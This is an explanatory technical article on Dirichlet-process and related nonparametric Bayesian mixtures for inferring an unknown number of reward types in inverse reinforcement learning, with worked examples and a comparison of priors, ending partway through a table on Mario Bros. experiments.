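# Bayesian nonparametric mixtures for an unknown number of demonstrator reward types

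## Inferring several reward functions when their number is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from a record of its behaviour. Most methods assume one agent with one goal, but records of human behaviour seldom fit that assumption. Driving logs, for example, may come from many drivers, some late for work and others taking a scenic drive, and usually nobody has labelled the logs by motive or knows how many motives there are. Bayesian nonparametric mixtures are statistical models that treat the number of different reward functions as unknown and estimate it together with the reward functions themselves and which agent has which one.

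A demonstrator is a person or agent whose behaviour, rankings or choices a researcher observes, and N is the number of demonstrators. A reward type (type for short) is a reward function that a group of demonstrators or recordings share. The type count K is the number of types with at least one member in the observed data.

### From reward to behaviour and back

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. It has states, actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a) that gives the immediate reward, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that reduces the weight of later rewards. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of a single demonstrator's states and actions.

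Immediate payoff alone predicts choices badly, since an action can pay nothing now and still lead somewhere good. The optimal Q-function takes care of this. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

Planning means solving this equation for all states at once.

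Observed behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many reward functions could explain the same trajectories, including one that is zero everywhere. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states reasonably explains the same behaviour, and conclude that the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward function R given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward.

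For the likelihood they assumed that a demonstrator picks better actions more often, without always picking the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(η Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(η Q*(s, a′))

This is the Boltzmann likelihood. The rationality parameter η sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Choices are random when η is 0 and nearly perfect when it is large. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities over its steps, assuming that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and is not exploring. Doubling every reward while halving η leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the product of the two can be inferred from behaviour, and the analyst has to fix the scale of one of them.

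The prior expresses the analyst's beliefs about the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the analyst has no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior when a few goal states should have much higher rewards than the rest. The likelihood takes the most computation, because each candidate R has its own Q*, which requires a separate round of planning.

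### Three travellers and two routes

All of this can be computed by hand in a small example. Demonstrators A, B and C each make the same journey ten times, choosing either a fast route or a scenic one each time. Let r be the reward of the fast route minus the reward of the scenic one. The problem has one step, so Q* equals the reward. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, the probability of choosing the fast route is then 1/(1 + exp(−ηr)).

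Set η = 1 and give r a standard logistic prior, a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The cumulative distribution function of that prior is the same curve, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), and so the chance of choosing fast is uniform between 0 and 1 before any data arrive. Averaging the likelihood over that uniform range gives the probability of a particular sequence of n choices that contains k fast ones:

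k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

| Demonstrator | Fast choices out of 10 | Probability of the sequence | Posterior mean chance of choosing fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1/110 | 0.83 |
| B | 8 | 1/495 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 1/110 | 0.17 |

The average over rewards has a closed form in the one-step problem, but generally not in problems with several steps, where the likelihood depends on the reward only through planning.

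### Pooling, fitting separately, and sharing a prior

If an analyst ignores the differences and fits one reward to all thirty choices, eighteen of which were fast, the estimated chance of choosing fast is 0.59. That describes somebody with a mild taste for speed, which none of the three travellers has. Fitting one reward to everyone also causes errors in richer problems. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011), a person imitated four driving styles in a highway simulator, and a learner that treated all the recordings as one driver's did worse than a learner that first sorted them by inferred goal.

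The opposite policy is to fit every trajectory separately. This never mixes incompatible goals, but it wastes data, because the analyst can't use B's behavior to learn about A's reward even if they want the same thing. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, add that a single trajectory may be too short to determine a reward. Still, in their small gridworld, methods that group trajectories did about as well as separate fits when each agent had supplied few trajectories, and did better only when each had supplied more.

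A middle way is to keep one reward per demonstration and assume they all come from a common distribution, which is unknown and learned from the data. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) develops this approach and tests it on up to 20 or so simulated random decision problems whose rewards came from one population, with a single 50-step demonstration for each. The model lost less value than one with a common reward for all, and the gain grew with the number of demonstrations, apparently because the population became easier to estimate. For the travellers, this approach would let B's and C's choices inform the estimate for A through the population. It could not identify A and B as holding the same reward, because the model has no groups. That may not matter to an analyst who only wants good individual estimates, but it is a limitation for one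 who wants to know what kinds of travellers there are.

### Finite mixtures and expectation-maximization

A finite mixture assigns each trajectory to one of J types, where J is fixed in advance. Type j has a reward function R_j and a proportion ρ_j, and the proportions sum to one. To produce a trajectory, the model draws a type according to the proportions and then draws actions from the Boltzmann likelihood under that type's reward. The unknowns are the rewards, the proportions and the type of each trajectory.

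Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted this model with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the labels and improving the parameters. The first step computes the probability z_ij that trajectory i belongs to type j. This is ρ_j times the probability of the trajectory under R_j, rescaled so that the z_ij for each trajectory sum to one. The second step sets each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over trajectories and refits each R_j to all the trajectories, weighting trajectory i by z_ij. Each refit is an ordinary single-reward problem, so it can use any existing inverse reinforcement learning method.

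Suppose the travellers are modelled with J = 2, equal proportions, and starting guesses that the first type chooses fast with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The first step assigns A and B to the first type with probabilities above 0.99, and C to the second with near certainty. The second step updates these probabilities of choosing fast to 0.85 and 0.10, which correspond to reward differences of about 1.74 and −2.16. After one round the algorithm has nearly settled, with A and B in one type and C in the other.

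But the analyst had to choose J, the number of types, in advance. With three types, the algorithm could have assigned A and B separate types and fitted their records slightly better. A mixture with more types can always match the fit of one with fewer, so the best attainable likelihood never falls as J grows and can't be used on its own to decide how many types to include.

In practice, people set J high and inspect the learned policies. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did so in a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, where one simulated expert avoided the puddles and another ignored them. From 12 trajectories and J = 5, they obtained two distinct policies and three copies, and they identified the two experts by hand. Choi and Kim tried the same algorithm on a simulated highway with three driving styles. With J = 6, it used 3.1 types on average over ten data sets, close to the true number. With J = 3, it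 used only 2.2 and learned far worse rewards, because it got stuck in poor local solutions. Setting J high can therefore give a rough estimate of the number of types, but it provides neither a probability for that estimate nor a principled rule for merging near-copies.

### Leaving the number open

The nonparametric alternative replaces the fixed list of J types with a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over infinitely many possible types and their proportions, of which any finite data set uses only some. Ferguson introduced the process in the 1970s, and Neal surveyed sampling algorithms for mixtures based on it in 2000. In marketing, Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg adopted it in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Models Using a Dirichlet Process Prior* (2004) because finite mixtures required them to estimate a large number of models separately. On supermarket scanner data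 for liquid detergents, they needed many mixture components to describe shoppers' tastes but could reduce them to far fewer segments that mattered to a manager. Choi and Kim brought the process into Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2012. The same year, Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a closely related prior to group single state-action pairs into subgoals, rather than to group demonstrators who share a reward. Some papers, including *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), credit Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf with the idea, but the Dirichlet prior in their paper governs the entries of one reward function, not the types. Later work has changed the reward model more than the clustering. For example, *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues,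 2021) learns an unknown number of nonlinear rewards with a neural network.

The model is meant to let the data inform the number of types and to allow for a new type at any time. A Bayesian model averages over possible rewards instead of picking the best one, as expectation-maximization does, and this averaging penalizes unnecessary types. If A and B share one reward, the probability of their twenty choices is 1/23,940. If each has a separate reward, it is 1/110 times 1/495, or 1/54,450. The data therefore favour a shared reward by a factor of 2.3, although separate rewards would fit each record a little better. For A and C, the data favour separate rewards by a factor of about 321. A fourth traveller may not resemble A, B or C, and the model reserves some probability for that case, whereas a finite mixture would have to assign the newcomer to an existing type.

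The number of types the model reports may be wrong. A factor of 2.3 is weak evidence, and a prior that favours many types could outweigh it. Choi and Kim recorded three trajectories from each of four *Mario Bros* players with deliberately different styles, and their method returned five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, and it split the player who liked killing enemies into two types, one of which disliked coins less than the other. That player may have been inconsistent, in which case the fifth type reflects a real difference in play, but it still makes the number of types a wrong count of the players.

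The inferred number of types can also depend on how long the sampler runs. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, simulated 20 trajectories from two types on a 10 × 10 grid. After 300 passes of the sampler through the data, they had three or four types, depending on the settings. After 500 passes they had two, with every trajectory correctly assigned. These are single runs in a preprint, and its claims about a harder case with three types conflict. The abstract reports the right number in all runs, but the results describe a run on another grid that reached three types for a while and then kept merging two of them. They attribute this to overlap in behaviour, since two of the three rewards led to much the same movements on their grids. A prior on the number of types cannot separate demonstrators who act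 alike.

Heavy computation is another reason many researchers still fix the number. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find few nonparametric Bayesian applications with continuous states and actions, and avoid the heavy computation by grouping trajectories by movement before learning rewards. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann assumption and a fixed finite set of rewards. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* defends choosing the number by hand because it sets the level of abstraction, and the researcher should decide how fine the distinctions ought to be. That is a fair point about A and B. Nine fast trips out of ten and eight out of ten may reflect one taste or two slightly different ones, and the better description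 depends partly on the analyst's purpose.

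## Setting the prior on the number of types

The choices alone do not settle whether A and B share a type, so the analyst needs a prior over partitions, which are divisions of the demonstrators into unlabelled groups. Three demonstrators have five partitions: all together, one pair and one alone (three ways), and all apart. Ten have 115,975, which is too many to assign probabilities one at a time, so the analyst needs a rule that generates the probabilities.

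### From a fixed list of types to an open one

The rule most people use comes from the finite mixture. A Bayesian who fits a finite mixture also needs a prior on the proportions ρ_1, …, ρ_J of its J types. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one, with the same parameter α/J for every type. When α/J is small, a few types hold most of the total.

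Suppose n demonstrators already have types, n_j of them type j. Averaging over the unknown proportions, the probability that the next demonstrator has type j is

(n_j + α/J) / (n + α)

It is as if every type started with α/J imaginary members. Now let J grow without limit. For a type that already has members, α/J shrinks to nothing and n_j/(n + α) remains. The probability of any particular empty type also shrinks to nothing, but there are J − K of them, and their combined probability is α(1 − K/J)/(n + α), which tends to α/(n + α). The result is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), named after customers who choose tables in a restaurant with unlimited seating:

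- join existing type j with probability n_j/(n + α)
- start a new type with probability α/(n + α)

The concentration α governs how readily new types appear. Multiplying these probabilities over all N demonstrators gives the probability of a whole partition with K groups of sizes n_1, …, n_K:

α^K × (n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + N − 1)]

The formula depends only on the number of groups and their sizes, not on the order in which the demonstrators arrived. This property is called exchangeability.

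### The Dirichlet process

The CRP determines which demonstrators share a type, but not each type's reward function. To complete the model, the analyst draws a reward function for each new type from a base distribution G_0, which is a prior over reward functions. Choi and Kim, for example, used independent normal distributions, one for each reward feature. The types in the underlying population and their proportions are together a draw from a Dirichlet process (DP).

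Under Ferguson's definition, a random distribution G is a Dirichlet process (DP) with concentration α and base distribution G_0 if, for every division of the space of rewards into regions U_1, …, U_m, the probabilities G(U_1), …, G(U_m) follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG_0(U_1), …, αG_0(U_m). For any region U, G(U) has mean G_0(U) and variance G_0(U)(1 − G_0(U))/(α + 1). *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (Krueger, Vij and Rashidi, 2018) uses this definition to model motorists' tastes in routes.

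The travellers' possible rewards fall into two regions, those that favour the fast route and those that favour the scenic one, and the logistic prior gives each region probability one half. The share of the population that prefers the fast route then has mean 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.35 when α = 1 and 0.05 when α = 99. With a large α, the population therefore closely resembles the base distribution and has many types, each with a small proportion.

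Draws from a DP are always discrete, even when the base distribution is continuous, and this is why two people can have exactly the same reward. The stick-breaking construction makes the discreteness visible. Take a stick of length one and break off a fraction B_1, drawn from a Beta(1, α) distribution. That piece is the proportion of the first type. Break off a fraction B_2 of what is left for the second type, and continue:

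ρ_i = B_i (1 − B_1)(1 − B_2)…(1 − B_{i−1})

Each type also gets its own reward from G_0. With α = 1, the pieces of the stick average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and an average of 1/1,024 of the stick remains after ten breaks. A program can therefore stop after a modest number of breaks with little error.

### All five partitions of the travellers

For three demonstrators and α = 1, the denominator of the partition formula is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The partition with all three in one group has prior probability 2/6, because (3 − 1)! = 2, and each of the other four has 1/6. Given a partition, the probability of the thirty choices is a product over groups, with each group's choices pooled under one reward. If A and B are grouped together and C is alone, this probability is 1/23,940 × 1/110 = 1/2,633,400.

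| Partition | Prior | Probability of the thirty choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 1/3 | 1/2,681,289,975 | 0.14% |
| A and B together, C apart | 1/6 | 1/2,633,400 | 69.0% |
| A and C together, B apart | 1/6 | 1/1,920,538,620 | 0.09% |
| B and C together, A apart | 1/6 | 1/387,987,600 | 0.47% |
| All three apart | 1/6 | 1/5,989,500 | 30.3% |

The posterior column is prior times probability, rescaled to sum to one. Two types are more probable than three, but 30.3% for three separate types is far from negligible. The ratio of 69.0 to 30.3 is again 2.3, because with α = 1 the prior gives these two partitions equal probability. In general, the prior odds of three separate types against A and B together are α to 1.

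### How many types to expect

The i-th demonstrator to arrive starts a new type with probability α/(α + i − 1). Adding these up gives the expected type count before the analyst sees any behaviour:

E(K) = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + N − 1)

For large N, the expected number of types grows like α log N. Some populations may produce new types faster, and two other priors are commonly used for populations that don't follow this pattern.

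The Pitman–Yor process adds a discount d between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the discount factor of a decision problem. A demonstrator joins type j with probability (n_j − d)/(n + α) and starts a new type with probability (α + dK)/(n + α), where α is often called the strength. Each existing type therefore raises the probability of a new one by d/(n + α). The ith stick-breaking fraction becomes Beta(1 − d, α + id). Setting d = 0 recovers the DP. Otherwise, the expected number of types grows like N^d, and many of them are small.

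In a mixture of finite mixtures (MFM), the analyst supposes that the population has some finite number J of types and puts an explicit prior p(J) on it. Given J, the proportions have a Dirichlet prior with the same parameter β for each type. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, showed that this model also has a restaurant rule. A demonstrator joins type j with weight n_j + β and starts a new type with weight β V(K + 1)/V(K), where K is the number of types so far and

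V(t) = Σ_J p(J) × J(J − 1)…(J − t + 1) / [βJ(βJ + 1)…(βJ + n)]

The factor J(J − 1)…(J − t + 1) is zero when t exceeds J, which rules out more types than the population has. A program can compute these coefficients in advance, since they don't depend on the behaviour.

Frühwirth-Schnatter, Malsiner-Walli and Grün (2020), in *Generalized mixtures of finite mixtures and telescoping sampling*, stress that the number of types in the population, J, differs from the number with members in the data, K, though applied work still often treats them as the same. If β = 1 and the population has J types, N demonstrators fill JN/(N + J − 1) of them on average. For example, twenty demonstrators from a population with thirty types would represent about twelve of them. A flat prior on J therefore does not give a flat prior on K. They also study a variant in which the Dirichlet parameter is α/J instead of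 a constant. This variant becomes the DP when all the prior probability moves to infinite J, so the CRP derivation above covers its limiting case.

The next table compares the expected number of types under three priors. The DP has α = 1, the Pitman–Yor process has strength 1 and d = 0.5, and the MFM has β = 1 and a geometric prior on J with mean 10, which Miller and Harrison used in a simulation.

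| Demonstrators | DP | Pitman–Yor | MFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 20.7 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 69.4 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 223.7 | 10.0 |

These values are exact sums, rounded. *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* (Wallach, Dicker and colleagues, 2008) gives an approximation for the Pitman–Yor process at large N. It would put 22.6 in the first row, so it is better to compute the sum when there are only a hundred demonstrators.

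The right growth pattern depends on the population of demonstrators. Lu, Li and Dunson (2018), in *Reducing over-clustering via the powered Chinese restaurant process*, concede that an infinitely large population is unlikely to have finitely many kinds of individual, which is an argument for the DP or the Pitman–Yor process. A finite J better describes a laboratory study that trained each participant on one of three goals, because the number of types has a known upper limit. If the number of types is finite, a DP with fixed α can keep overestimating it no matter how much data is collected, as Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*.

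### Large types grow faster

Under the CRP, the probability of joining a type is proportional to its size (the rich-get-richer effect), which produces a few large types and a tail of small ones. With α = 1, the expected number of types with exactly M members is 1/M, for any M up to N. Among 100 demonstrators, about 2.1 of the expected 5.2 types therefore have four members or fewer.

Researchers who have no reason to expect such lopsided groups have altered the rule. Wallach and colleagues studied the uniform process, in which a demonstrator joins each of the K existing types with probability 1/(K + α), whatever its size, and starts a new one with probability α/(K + α). *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions* (Poux-Medard, Velcin and Loudcher, 2021) replaces n_j with n_j^r, so that the probability of joining type j is n_j^r/(α + Σ_k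 n_k^r). This is the CRP at r = 1 and the uniform process at r = 0. Values of r between 0 and 1 weaken the rich-get-richer effect.

Lu and colleagues proposed the same formula earlier, for the opposite purpose. They object that the DP leaves many tiny groups the data do not need, so they require r to be greater than 1, which strengthens the rich-get-richer effect and removes those groups. Poux-Medard and colleagues worry that the DP can also lose a small but real group, such as a minor news story in a stream of posts, in a large one.

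Suppose that one type has 90 members and another has 10, with α = 1. The next demonstrator's probabilities, before anyone looks at the new person's behaviour, are:

| Prior | Joins the type of 90 | Joins the type of 10 | New type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5 | 88.6% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| MFM, as in the table above | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.05% |
| Powered CRP, r = 0.5 | 69.5% | 23.2% | 7.3% |
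| Uniform process | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Powered CRP, r = 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.01% |

The Pitman–Yor process hardly changes the balance between the two existing types. It mostly affects the chance of a new one.

Lee and Sang (2022), in *Why the Rich Get Richer?*, explain why the effect is so hard to avoid. In all of the common exchangeable priors, the probability of a partition is a term for the number of groups times a factor W(n_j) for each group. Adding a member to a group of size s multiplies this probability by W(s + 1)/W(s), so the ratio determines how strongly the prior favors joining a group of that size. Lee and Sang call a prior projective if dropping one person from the prior for N + 1 demonstrators gives the prior for N. Earlier results by Gnedin and Pitman show that if a prior of this form is also projective, then apart from a limiting case the ratio must equal s − σ for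 some constant σ below 1, and so it rises with s. The constant σ is 0 for the DP, d for the Pitman–Yor process and −β for the MFM.

As σ goes to minus infinity, the pull becomes the same for all sizes. This limit corresponds to a population of J equally common types, with a prior on J. Lee and Sang prove that no other exchangeable and projective prior is neutral about balance. Assuming that all types are equally common is itself a substantial assumption about people. A prior that favours equal groups cannot be both exchangeable and projective.

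The uniform process is not exchangeable, so the probability of a partition depends on the order of arrival. If α = 1 and travellers A, B and C arrive in that order, the probability that A and B share a type and C has its own is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If C arrives between A and B, the probability of the same partition is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Under the CRP it is 1/6 in both cases. An analyst who has no natural order for the demonstrators would have to defend an arbitrary one. Wallach and colleagues argue that the effect of order is small in practice. When they reordered real documents, the prior probability of a given grouping stayed fairly stable. On a collection of carbon nanotechnology patents, the uniform process also predicted unseen documents better than the DP. However, those data sets are much larger than most sets of demonstrators.

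Without projectivity, adding a person changes the prior for the people already in the data. Lee and Sang consider this harmless for grouping a fixed data set but undesirable for assigning new people to groups.

### Choosing α

The simplest way to choose α is to guess the number of types, set the expected-count sum equal to that guess, and solve for α. For 100 demonstrators, a guess of three types gives α of about 0.43, and a guess of ten gives about 2.6. The guess sets only the mean of the prior on the number of types. With α = 1, for example, the number of types among 100 demonstrators has mean 5.2 and standard deviation 1.9.

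The solution for α also holds for only one sample size. With α = 0.43 the expected count is three at N = 100 but about five at N = 10,000, though the population and the analyst's beliefs are the same. Poux-Medard and colleagues object to tuning α because the analyst would have to retune it whenever more of the same data arrived. Lu and colleagues gave the CRP what they call an unfair advantage by setting α so that α log N equalled the true number of groups, which was three in their simulations. The CRP did better than with α = 1 but still tended to find too many groups, so a good guess at the number of groups does not guarantee a good estimate. Their data were points from bell-shaped clusters, not behaviour, so the size of the error may not carry over to rewards.

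For the travellers the choice makes a visible difference. The next table repeats the five-partition calculation under other priors.

| Prior | A and B together, C apart | All three apart |
|---|---|---|
| DP, α = 0.2 | 90% | 8% |
| DP, α = 1 | 69% | 30% |
| DP, α = 5 | 31% | 69% |
| Pitman–Yor, strength 1, d = 0.5 | 36% | 64% |
| MFM, β = 1, mean of J = 10 | 42% | 57% |
| MFM, β = 1, mean of J = 2 | 77% | 21% |

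The last row uses a long-tailed prior on J that Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues recommend for clustering. It gives a probability of 0.57 to there being only one type. Under every prior in the table, C is almost certainly of a different type from A and B, and the evidence is strong enough that this would hold under any sensible prior. Whether A and B differ depends mostly on the prior, and an analyst who reports only the DP with α = 1 would hide this dependence.

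A common alternative to fixing α is to give it a prior. Escobar and West proposed a gamma distribution in 1995, and it became the standard choice. Given the partition, α appears in the partition formula only through α^K/[α(α + 1)…(α + N − 1)], so the data inform α only through the number of types, K. Updating α therefore requires no planning, however long the reward likelihood takes to compute. Miller and Harrison used an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is a gamma with both parameters equal to 1.

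Analysts who want a noncommittal prior on α sometimes choose a gamma distribution with two tiny, equal parameters, because it has mean 1 and a huge variance. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues warn that under a DP this prior is very informative about the number of types, with its probability concentrated on one type and on a count that grows without bound. If both parameters equal 0.01, about 92% of the probability falls on values of α below 0.01, for which the expected number of types among 100 demonstrators is less than 1.06. Most of the prior probability therefore falls on values of α that make it nearly certain that all the demonstrators share one reward type. Simulating type counts from the prior before fitting would reveal the problem.

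### How the base distribution affects the count

The base distribution G_0 affects the number of types as well as their rewards. The model weights the option of assigning a demonstrator to a new type by α times the probability of the demonstrator's behaviour, averaged over all the rewards that G_0 allows. If G_0 is very spread out, most of those rewards predict the behaviour badly and the average is low. Existing types are less affected because their members' behaviour has already narrowed down their rewards, so a very spread-out G_0 tends to produce fewer types.

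An analyst who didn't want to prejudge anything might replace the mild logistic prior for the travellers with a uniform distribution for the reward difference r between −50 and 50. The probability of A's choices then falls from 1/110 to 1/900, and that of B's from 1/495 to 1/7,200. With a shared reward, the probability of A's and B's choices together falls from 1/23,940 to 1/290,700. Separate rewards lose more because the prior for each is spread over a wider range, so the factor in favour of sharing rises from 2.3 to about 22. With α = 1, the posterior probability of three separate types drops from 30.3% to 4.2%, although the travellers' choices are the same. If the range were about −6,000 to 6,000, a single type for all three would be as probable as the partition that sets C apart, even though C's record is the mirror image of A's.

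The uniform prior is also not very neutral, because it places 90% of its probability on reward differences greater than 5 in size, and a traveller with such a reward picks the same route more than 99 times in 100. The logistic prior is closer to neutral because it spreads the chance of choosing fast evenly. A base distribution concentrated tightly around zero also merges people, because it allows no type to have a strong preference.

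The effect multiplies with more reward features. If the behaviour tightly constrains six of them, doubling the width of the prior on each divides the average probability for a new type by about 2^6 = 64. Miller and Harrison encountered a version of this problem with a standard data set of galaxy velocities. They noted that the spread for the group means, which they had copied from earlier work, might be a bit too large and might affect the number of groups.

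The effect is not always large. Choi and Kim simulated highway driving with three true driving styles and found an average of 3.3 types with a uniform base distribution and 3.1 with a normal one. The learned rewards were about equally good. But their three drivers behaved very differently, and the prior has little influence on the results with such data. For people as similar as A and B, an analyst can simulate behaviour from rewards drawn from G_0, adjust its width until the behaviour looks plausible, and then refit with a base distribution twice as wide to check whether the same types appear.

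## Deciding whether to cluster trajectories, demonstrators or both

The calculations so far grouped travellers, so each traveller's ten journeys were always in the same group. Most work on reward types groups individual trajectories instead. Choi and Kim assign a type to each trajectory separately, without using information about who produced it, and Arora and Doshi describe the usual input as mixed trajectories from one expert or several. An analyst who knows who produced each trajectory can also require each person to have one type, or let each person have several types in their own proportions.

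### Three likelihoods

Suppose demonstrator i supplies M_i trajectories, X_i1, X_i2, …. The population has types with rewards R_1, R_2, … and proportions ρ_1, ρ_2, …. P(X | R) is the Boltzmann probability of trajectory X under reward R.

If the analyst clusters trajectories, each one draws its own type, and the likelihood is

Π_i Π_m Σ_j ρ_j P(X_im | R_j)

If the analyst clusters demonstrators, each person draws one type and keeps it for every trajectory:

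Π_i Σ_j ρ_j Π_m P(X_im | R_j)

In a hierarchical DP, demonstrator i has personal proportions π_i1, π_i2, … over the same types:

Π_i Π_m Σ_j π_ij P(X_im | R_j)

The formulas differ in where they sum over types and in whose type proportions they use. When the analyst clusters trajectories, the likelihood doesn't depend on who produced each one, so the analyst doesn't need demonstrator labels, and one person can appear under several types. When the analyst clusters demonstrators, the formula multiplies the probabilities of each person's trajectories before summing over types, so weak evidence from many trajectories adds up.

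Clustering demonstrators gives each person a single reward type, which is a drawback because people sometimes want different things on different days. Suppose a fourth traveller, D, records ten journeys in each of two weeks. D takes the fast route nine times in a busy working week and once in a holiday week. A single type fitted to all twenty journeys has a posterior mean chance of choosing fast of 0.5, so D looks indifferent between the routes despite having a clear preference in each week. If the analyst treats each week as a trajectory and clusters trajectories, the working week has the same counts as A's record and the holiday week the same counts as C's. The Bayes factor in favour of separate rewards for the two weeks is therefore 321, the same as for A and C.

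Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, argue for learning several rewards because one person's behaviour may be inconsistent and because a data set may combine recordings from many users. A model that clusters trajectories cannot distinguish these situations, because it returns two types whether two people each have one goal or one person has two goals.

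A type can also be a way of doing a task rather than a goal. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) considers an expert who switches between ways of solving the same problem, such as a worker who alternates between two techniques for sorting onions. Each technique gets its own reward function, though the worker's goal stays the same. Mone and colleagues similarly define a behavioural mode as a reward that covers the intention and, where it applies, the strategy. Clustering demonstrators makes more sense for a stable trait, such as cautious driving, than for a technique that the same person can change from hour to hour.

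Demonstrators' identities are also easier to get than their reward types. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, point out that several studies assume each demonstration is labeled with its intention, and that such labels can be expensive or impossible to obtain. An identity label only has to show that two recordings came from the same person, and an account or vehicle number is often enough for that.

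### How much a single recording can show

Suppose the analyst has the thirty journeys of A, B and C as separate recordings without names. One possible explanation is that two thirds of journeys come from a type that picks the fast route with probability 0.85, and one third from a type that picks it with probability 0.10. Another is that all journeys come from a single type that picks it with probability 0.6. Under both, an unnamed journey takes the fast route with probability 0.6, since 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.6. The two explanations therefore give the same probability to any set of unnamed journeys, so collecting more of them wouldn't help tell the explanations apart.

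Knowing which demonstrator made each choice changes the comparison. The probability of A's record is 0.6^9 × 0.4 = 0.0040 under the single type. Under the two types, if A has one type throughout, it is about 0.0232, or 5.7 times as high. The corresponding factor is 1.5 for B and 82 for C, so the same thirty choices now favour the two-type explanation by a factor of about 700.

A pair of recordings also gives little evidence about whether two people share a reward type. If each person takes one journey and both choose the fast route, the probability of their choices is 1/3 with a shared reward and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 with separate rewards, so the evidence favours a shared type by only 4 to 3. If one chooses fast and the other scenic, the probabilities are 1/6 and 1/4, so the evidence favours separate types by 3 to 2. With α = 1, the probability that the two share a type moves only from 50% to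 57% in the first case and to 40% in the second.

The next table extends the calculation to people who make several journeys and never vary their choice.

| Journeys per person | Both always fast: factor for a shared type | One always fast, one always scenic: factor for separate types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 77 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 32,065 |

In this range, each extra journey multiplies the factor for separate types by between 2.2 and 3.5, but adds only about 0.5 to the factor for a shared type. Ten choices each therefore separate A from C decisively, even though A and C vary their choices a little. When two people both make the same choice all ten times, there is still reasonable doubt about whether they share a type. An analyst can expect to be more confident about which people differ than about which are the same.

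How reliably a trajectory can be clustered depends on how many informative choices it contains, and a long trajectory can contain few. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman describe a driver heading for one of three destinations that share a road as far as the first exit. The states and actions before the exit are the same for all three, so a recording that stops there has the same likelihood under each reward, however long it is. A model that clusters trajectories can then infer the recording's type only from the prior.

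The unit of clustering also changes the prior. With α = 1, the expected number of types is 1.8 for three demonstrators but 4.0 for thirty journeys. Clustering journeys also gives only a 10% prior probability that all ten of A's journeys have the same type, although most analysts would expect some consistency from one person. An analyst who switches units should choose α again.

### Twelve games of Mario Bros.

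Choi and Kim clustered trajectories from four *Mario Bros.* players whose habits they already knew, without giving the method the players' identities, and it found five types. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and "speedy Gonzales" avoided both. Choi and Kim had a simulator of the game but no model of its transitions, so they learned the rewards with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not need a transition model. The experiment therefore does not test the planning-based Boltzmann likelihood.

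They compared the Dirichlet process method with the expectation-maximization method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, with the number of types capped at four and at eight. The table gives the type of each player's three games. The type numbers are arbitrary and don't correspond across columns.

| Player | Dirichlet process | Expectation-maximization, J = 4 | Expectation-maximization, J = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
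| Expert | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
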